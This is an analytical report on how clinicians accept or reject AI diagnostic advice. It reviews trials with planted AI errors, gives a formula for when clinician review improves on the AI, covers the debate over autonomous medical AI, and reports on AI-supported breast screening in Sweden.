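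The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. The software gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them when they read the image alone. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35%, six of 10 readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests without the AI, and two did with it. If that explanation is right, whether a false alarm misleads readers depends partly on how high its score is.

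*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors follow a chatbot's wrong advice even when they know that chatbots make mistakes and are free not to consult one. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*), involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

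Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

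Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. Those with error-free recommendations listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the errors.

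The average scores differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily end up with more skilled doctors. The adjusted figure is a statistical model's estimate of what the difference would have been if the groups had matched on the factors included in the model. It is larger than the raw difference, which suggests that the physicians who saw the errors had some advantage to begin with, and that this hid part of the errors' effect on scores.

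Both figures understate how much the planted errors harmed diagnosis in the cases that contained them, because each figure averages over all six cases and only three had errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. The loss was presumably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, since a planted error could hardly mislead someone who never read it.

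The trial is good evidence that doctors can still follow wrong advice after 20 hours of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians who saw the errors did worse than they would have with references alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a way to make doctors more careful.

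### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from case outcomes that an AI system was bad, even when they saw every outcome immediately.

In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 labeled as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, supposedly by an AI system. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because under either one 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug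 had no effect.

After the last patient, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each type of patient. The correct rating was 50 for both types in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second. The table gives the average treatment decisions and ratings, along with the recoveries expected from the programmed odds.

| Experiment and AI label (30 patients each) | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | Physicians' rating of the drug |
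|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.5 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with 48% of "low sensitivity" patients. The whole difference arose because physicians had given more of the "high sensitivity" patients a drug that worked, but it made the AI look right. To see the error, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients only, who recovered equally often under both labels.

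In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered under either label. However, physicians had given the drug to twice as many "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw about 16 of them recover after taking it, compared with about eight "low sensitivity" patients. A physician who counted successes would have thought the drug worked better for "high sensitivity" patients. Comparison with untreated patients showed that it was useless, since about 13 of the 19 "low sensitivity" patients who did not take it recovered, the same proportion as among those who did.

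Vinas and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug more highly for them. But this is a correlation, and physicians who already thought well of the drug might have prescribed it more.

The result bears on Durán and Jongsma's view that a history of successful use gives doctors good reason to rely on a system whose workings they cannot see. When doctors act on a system's predictions, their actions can make false predictions appear to come true. A track record is then poor evidence that the system is reliable, unless someone compares patients who received the same treatment.

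The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or proven, so it was reasonable for them to start by following the labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that this may have been sensible deference rather than bias. That defence is weaker for the ratings the physicians gave at the end, after each had seen 60 outcomes. However, the ratings in the second experiment cannot be attributed entirely to the AI, because people often come to believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians saw the patients without labels. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two types of patient can be attributed to the AI's classification.

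Physicians in the first experiment also reported how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug. Physicians who were wary of AI were apparently about as likely to act on its labels as those who were enthusiastic about it.

### Doubting the advice but accepting it

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and acceptance separately for each piece of advice. Their pilot study had 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases of common adult complaints, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated on a seven-point scale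 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. After giving these ratings, they learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one.

The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. Their average trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other differences, so as a group they sensed a problem before anyone told them. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones. Average trust then fell from 5.4 to 3.6 in one of the two sets of cases and to 3.5 in the other, but 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the recommendation.

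These are group averages, so they don't prove that the same people doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Some participants may have spotted the error and rejected the advice, while others missed it. But if a survey showed that a hospital's staff trusted bad advice less, the hospital still could not conclude that they were rejecting it.

Participants might have had several reasons to accept advice they doubted. The cases were a few lines long, and participants could not examine a patient or order a test. They could only accept or reject the advice, whereas a nurse on a ward could ask a doctor or wait. Nurses also do not normally diagnose these complaints on their own. These conditions probably raised the acceptance rate above what the same people would show in their own jobs. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 decisions not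 recorded in time as rejections, which lowered the rate slightly. Excluding those decisions, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations.

The result is more worrying because participants learned after every case whether the advice had been right. By the end, it had been wrong more often than not, yet they still accepted a large share of it. Their trust declined over the session in one set of cases but not in the other.

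### How much experience helps

The most dramatic result on clinicians' experience rests on only ten decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviour relevant to autism and suggests whether the child has it. They gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two with the software and two without. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were right in none of four decisions (0%), while those who had finished training were right in four of six (67%). The difference between the groups depended significantly on whether the software was right.

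The cases also had problems. The software was wrong about two children. It suggested that one of them, whom the researchers called River, did not have autism, but the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in River's notes stating that the child did. Two of six clinicians got River's case right with the software, and three of six did without it. Since half of the unaided clinicians got the case wrong even though the notes stated the diagnosis, it is hard to know what effect the software had. Leroy and colleagues also scored clinicians' decisions about whether to refer a child for an autism evaluation against an expert's diagnosis, but referring a child who turns out not to have autism can be good practice. The study is too small and too flawed to support any particular estimate, though its results point in the same direction as those of the imaging experiments.

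In those experiments, experience in the task itself partly protected readers from wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists who got wrong advice were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, who called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it. These groups supplied only 30 readings each, so a modest effect on the most experienced readers could have gone undetected.

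Seniority itself seems to matter less. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but years of practice did not significantly predict who would always follow wrong advice. Wrong advice also reduced accuracy about as much for radiologists as for less specialised physicians, who were less accurate to begin with. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians with an average of 13 years' experience made much the same mistakes as members of the public had made in an earlier version of the task. However, the disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no special knowledge to draw on.

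Experience may help when it lets clinicians form their own view to compare with the advice, as a radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms can. The pilot study with nurses is consistent with this. Trust dropped more for wrong advice among participants with more than 10 years of experience, and the drop was smaller on cases that people found difficult. But Choudhury and colleagues treat both findings as tentative, and the findings concern trust, not the decision to accept or reject advice.

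The doctors most exposed to wrong advice may also benefit most from correct advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from an LLM significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. Restricting the software to experts would therefore avoid some errors but withhold it from the doctors it helps most.

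### From planted errors to ordinary practice

In most of these experiments, between about a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. Some products are wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue samples, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Other products are wrong about as often as the AI in the experiments. The Danish hospital's bleed detector, for example, was wrong on a quarter of its scans.

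A study with a high share of wrong advice overstates how many mistakes AI would cause in practice. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong advice. If 11 of 21 recommendations are wrong, as in the pilot study, clinicians will accept wrong advice in about 26 of every 100 cases. At the lung software's error rate, they would do so in about 1 of every 100.

But the same high share of wrong advice probably makes clinicians look better at catching each error than they would be in practice. They have more reason to check software they have just seen fail several times than software that has been right 40 times in a row. The 10 mammograms with correct advice in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment reproduced only a little of the confidence that months of good advice might build. An experiment with realistic error rates would need many more cases, because a clinician using the lung software would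 have to read more than 40 samples to encounter one error.

Using simulated cases can bias the results in either direction. Participants may accept more wrong advice than they would at work, because carelessness harms no patient and they usually cannot repeat a test or talk to the family. But they may accept less because they can concentrate on one case without interruptions. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had more than 12 minutes per case on average, which is more than many doctors get. Volunteers for a study of AI advice may also suspect that some of the advice is false. It isn't clear which effects are stronger.

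The participants tend to be early in their careers. About 72% of the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were aged 25 to 34, so the results probably overstate how often senior radiologists would follow wrong advice, but are a fairly good guide to how the doctors on duty at night would behave. Small samples also make the estimates very uncertain, though they don't bias them in any particular direction. With nine or 10 readers, one unusually trusting person can noticeably change the result.

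Researchers may also plant errors in cases that a careful clinician would get right. Real software often fails on cases that are hard for people too, such as the calcium deposits that set off false alarms in Denmark. In the Nottingham experiment, readers working alone wrongly recalled about four in five of the healthy women whose mammograms triggered false alarms from the software. Clinicians may therefore catch fewer of a real product's errors than of planted ones, but they would also have made more of the real product's errors without its advice.

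## When does a clinician's review improve on the AI, and when does it make results worse?

Trials with planted errors measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Review can also fail when a clinician overrules correct advice. Whether review improves on the AI depends on how often clinicians make each mistake and how often the AI is right.

### The accuracy of clinician and AI together

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *f* be the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and *r* the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong. (In the earlier formula for agreement, *r* stood for the share of right advice, which is now *a*.) The final answer is right either because the AI was right and the clinician kept its answer, or because the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it. Adding the two gives the accuracy of the team, *T*:

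*T* = *a* · *f* + (1 − *a*) · *r*

Without review, accuracy would be *a*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *a*) · *r* is greater than *a* · (1 − *f*), which means that the clinician corrects more errors than he or she introduces.

For a yes-or-no question, 1 − *f* is the under-reliance rate and 1 − *r* is the over-reliance rate. With more than two possible answers, 1 − *r* can exceed the over-reliance rate, because a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

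The table shows how a reviewer with an *f* of 0.98 and an *r* of 0.40 would affect the results of 1,000 cases as the AI improves. That *r* is typical of the planted-error trials.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Team's accuracy | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 40 | 92.2% | +2.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 95.1% | +0.1 points |
| 97% | 19.4 | 12 | 96.3% | −0.7 points |
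| 99% | 19.8 | 4 | 97.4% | −1.6 points |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the reviewer might wrongly change. Review stops helping when *a* reaches *r* / (*r* + 1 − *f*), which is about 95.2% here. A hospital could easily miss that point because the team's accuracy keeps rising as the AI improves. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare the team's answers with the answers the AI gave before review.

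The standard for a useful reviewer also rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. Rearranged, the condition for review to help is that *r* / (1 − *f*) must exceed *a* / (1 − *a*). This reviewer's ratio of 20 is above the 9 needed when the AI is 90% accurate, but below the roughly 32 needed at 97% and the 99 needed at 99%. With an AI that is 99% accurate, a reviewer who still corrected 40% of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 right answers to improve on it.

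A clinician who accepts everything has an *f* of 1 and an *r* of 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI and the review only wastes time. The team can be less accurate than the AI only if the clinician changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. Over-reliance alone therefore cannot make a team worse than its AI, although it can make a clinician worse than he or she would have been unaided.

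The formula does not include the clinician's unaided accuracy. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it by correcting some of its errors and leaving its other answers unchanged.

In practice, *f* and *r* can change. A reviewer who finds that the software is nearly always right may overrule it less, which raises *f*, and may also check it less, which lowers *r*. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. When the AI is 97% accurate, the example reviewer adds 19.4 errors and removes 12. Patients would still benefit overall if the errors removed were on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as those added. This might be the case if the reviewer caught missed bleeds but caused some unnecessary repeat scans.

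### Rejecting advice that is right

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI system's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong.

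The clinicians were right in 64% of cases before seeing the AI's rating and 65% afterwards. If they had accepted every rating, they would have been right in 79%. The published counts give an *f* of about 0.70 and an *r* of about 0.44. At those rates, review would improve on the AI only if the AI were right less than about 60% of the time.

In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The dermatologist changed to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 of them (14%). So the dermatologists seldom changed their minds, and were no more likely to do so when the AI was right. They did move their ratings slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but usually not far enough to change the answer. Either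 the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right in 90% of all cases, so there was a lot to gain from knowing which to believe.

The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. Küper counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a cancer got no credit. In a clinic, that dermatologist might well have taken a tissue sample. The dermatologists may also have thought they were more than 80% accurate themselves, which would make it reasonable to keep their own answers.

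Doctors with less specialised training accepted more advice but were still less accurate than the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish physicians and medical students looked at images of 21 children's eardrums and chose between a normal ear, an acute infection, and fluid without acute infection. They then diagnosed the same images in a new order, with suggestions that appeared to come from AI. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 18 of the 21 (86%) were right.

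| Clinical experience | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI | When the AI was right (*f*) | When the AI was wrong (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 64% | 74% | 83% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 61% | 73% | 81% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 64% | 75% | 83% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 69% | 80% | 87% | 36% |

Every group did better with the AI than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. The most experienced physicians had more than twice the students' *r*, but their *f* was only slightly higher. Experience helped them reject wrong suggestions much more than it helped them accept right ones. The most experienced group's accuracy on the three images with wrong suggestions still fell from 56% unaided to 36% with the AI, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group.

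Distrust was not the only reason for the low *f*. In 3,132 cases, the participant's first diagnosis and the AI's suggestion were both right, yet in 284 of them the participant chose a wrong diagnosis the second time. Nobody was overruling the AI there in any deliberate sense. The participants had 30 seconds per image and some were probably guessing, and a person who guesses will spoil some right answers however much they trust the software. (The paper's counts of individual decisions imply that accuracy with AI was about 70% overall, not the 75% it reports, which would put the participants even further below the AI.)

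Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, measured over-reliance and aversion in the same physicians. Three physicians ranked three AI models' answers to 315 cases, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. One model could use tools such as literature searches and showed the results. Another was the same model without tools. The researchers counted an answer as trusted if the physician ranked it first.

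| Model | Wrong answers ranked first (over-reliance) | Right answers not ranked first (aversion) |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| Without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

The figure of 52.9% overstates aversion because, when two models gave the right answer, the physician could rank only one of them first, and the other counted as a case of aversion. The physicians made no diagnosis of their own, so the study gives no value for *f* or *r*. It shows at most that the same few doctors can make both kinds of error with the same software.

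### Comparing the team with the AI alone

In most trials of LLMs, as in the two image experiments, the team scored between the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates three trials that scored physicians alone, physicians with AI and AI alone. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. In 2025, they gave 92 physicians five cases that required decisions about treatment and further care. McDuff and colleagues (2025) had 20 physicians list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, 302 in all, and counted how often the list included the right one.

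| Experiment | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Küper, skin lesions | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 64% | 75% | 86% |

Physicians with AI did about as well as the AI alone in Goh and colleagues' management trial, but clearly worse in the other four experiments. Goh and colleagues awarded partial credit, so nobody can calculate *f* and *r* from their scores. Physicians rejecting good advice also can't entirely explain the 16-point gap in their diagnostic trial, because a physician who uses a chatbot decides what to ask it, and may ask a poor question or skip part of the reply.

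The pattern also appears outside medicine. According to Medical Economics, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working together improved results when people were better than the AI alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI alone. At least 20 of the experiments were medical. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

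If an AI is more accurate overall than a person, it must be right in most of the cases where only one of them is right. In Küper's experiment, the AI was right in 1,384 of 1,953 such cases, or 71%. People who usually keep their own answer when they disagree with a more accurate AI will therefore lose more correct answers than they gain. They can still improve on the AI, but only if they can tell when their own answer is right.

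In a review of melanoma diagnosis, doctors seem to have improved on the AI. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies that collected data from patients as they came in. AI alone detected 80.9% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75.6% of other lesions, about the same as dermatologists alone. Dermatologists with AI detected 91.9% and cleared 83.7%. However, the figures for dermatologists with AI come from one study with 38 melanomas, while those for AI alone are averages over several studies with different patients and software. Most of the studies also had a high risk of bias. The result is encouraging because a team has the best chance of beating both its members when they perform about equally well, but it is weak evidence that dermatologists with AI did better than either alone.

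Most prominent results from 2026 compare the AI with physicians who did not have it. They estimate *a*, but not how a reviewer would change the AI's answers. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model gave second opinions on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Two doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists a study by Ferber and colleagues in *Nature*, in which AI correctly diagnosed 87.8% of cases from simulated emergency records, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

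Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the *Science* study, said in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but not that using them would improve care. The models read text that clinicians had already gathered by examining patients, reading old records and calling other people. Without that work, the AI's accuracy might be lower. Rodman suggests having the models watch for signs that a doctor is going wrong, rather than having doctors review the AI.

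Whether an AI outperforms physicians also depends on how experienced they are. Anriot and colleagues tested a recent model against 652 physicians on skin cancer cases. The model outperformed the less experienced physicians but not the experts, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found applies here, expert review would probably improve the model's results, while review by a beginner might make them worse.

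### The argument that supervision may worsen care

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue from such evidence that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five "cognitive" tasks. The tasks are gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

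They argue that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at the five tasks, and that when AI is consistently better than people working alone, it is also better than people working with AI. They also argue that the gap will grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who depend on it may lose their skills.

For the first part, they cite several large differences:

- In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians.
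- OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians on 302 of them.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

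Only the insulin trial followed the treatment of real patients. Physicians can look things up at work, so the Microsoft comparison is weak evidence of how well they would do there.

The essay relies on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial for the second part. It attributes the losses partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. In the formula, aversion would make a reviewer less useful by lowering *f*, and loss of skill would do so by lowering *r*.

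The four authors acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated, and they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet Goh and colleagues' trial, one of their main examples of physicians making an AI's results worse, used GPT-4, which is also out of date, so the same objection applies to it. Newer models are much better, which strengthens the claim about AI's accuracy, but trials with GPT-4 cannot show how physicians would respond to advice from a better model.

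Three of the four have financial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla's company, Curai Health, offers primary care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's claim plausible, replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. These financial interests are a good reason to check which studies the four chose, but they don't make the essay's arithmetic wrong.

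### Replies to the essay

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that the essay measures the wrong thing. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, and have often found that better scores did not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

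That is a serious objection to the essay's claim about better care. A team can become more accurate without affecting patients if, for example, the extra correct diagnoses do not change the treatment. But the Kenyan trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it does not show whether AI alone would have done better or worse. By Ranji's reasoning, defenders of review would also need to show that it improves patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy.

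John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department, and said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He also objected that some of the studies in the essay were simulations and that others contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site relaying a *Wired* report. The association has interests of its own, since it represents physicians and in November 2026 called for laws to protect them from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*).

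Whyte's example was a *Nature Medicine* study by Bean and colleagues in which people without medical training struggled to get good medical advice from chatbots. The physician Robert Wachter used the same study to argue that patients often don't know which details matter, so a doctor has to ask. In a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants were describing someone else's illness from a written case. A participant might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache" when the case described the worst headache of the patient's life. Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient would not make that mistake.

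They also cited a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, which comes closer than the simulations to testing their claim. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. Reviewers judged the physicians' recommendations to be worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which criticises what appears to be the same study, notes that the patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged the recommendations also knew more than they should have about the source of each one. Some of the treating physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and so may not have been reviewing the AI at all.

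The formula supports part of the essay. If *f* and *r* stay the same, there is a level of accuracy above which review makes results worse, and a more accurate AI is more likely to exceed it. So to defend review at every level of accuracy, the American Medical Association would have to show that physicians correct more mistakes than they add, not just that AI makes mistakes.

But the essay's second step does not follow from the first. A physician's review can improve on an AI that is more accurate than the physician, as the example reviewer's does when the AI is 90% accurate. AI alone has usually beaten the team in past experiments, but most of those were outside medicine, and the result could change if physicians learned to use AI better. To test whether AI alone beats the team, researchers would need to record the AI's answer, the physician's final answer and the correct answer for the same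 real patients. The well-known 2026 comparisons of AI with physicians working alone do not do this.

Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. He still objects that physicians do much besides choosing diagnoses and treatments. He compares them to a doorman whose employer may discover only after replacing him how much he did besides opening the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a less accurate physician in charge might cause deaths, unlike keeping a doorman. If they are right about accuracy, patients could still have a doctor or nurse to talk to, but that person would not necessarily need the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

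Rodman and another physician, Parsons, defend that power for treatment decisions. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that clinicians must continue to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome, no matter how accurate AI becomes. The formula cannot settle this argument, because it applies only to questions with a right answer.

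### Reviewing only some of the cases

Where there is a right answer, a hospital can have clinicians review only some cases. In the earlier example, the software misreads 30 of 1,000 scans, and 24 of those errors are among 200 scans that a radiologist can tell beforehand are difficult. The software is right on 88% of the difficult scans and on more than 99% of the other 800. Suppose the radiologist has the example reviewer's *f* of 0.98 and *r* of 0.40 for both groups.

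| Scans reviewed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Final correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 970 |
| All 1,000 | 19.4 | 12 | about 963 |
| The 200 difficult ones | 3.5 | 9.6 | about 976 |

The radiologist makes results worse by reviewing every scan, but improves on the software by reviewing only the difficult ones. This gain depends on identifying the difficult scans in advance. Software might do this by giving no answer when its confidence is low, as it did for about a fifth of the urgent-care patients. Under this approach, the software would also report the other 800 scans without a radiologist, six of them wrongly.

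## What happens to reliance in real clinics and over time?

Working clinics differ from the planted-error experiments in that serious AI errors can be hundreds of cases apart, the patients are real, and a colleague may look at the same scan. The best evidence on reliance under these conditions comes from two breast screening studies, which covered more than half a million women, and from primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where a language model checks clinicians' notes.

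### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.

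*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

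| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer given the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

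Some interval cancers are cancers that a radiologist overlooked, so if radiologists had cleared mammograms with low AI scores too readily, the interval cancer rate should have risen. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial is good evidence that radiologists did not miss many more cancers, even though they did 44% fewer readings.

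The extra detections are harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed over the next two years. So most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected for at least two years without AI. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early, but others might never have harmed the woman.

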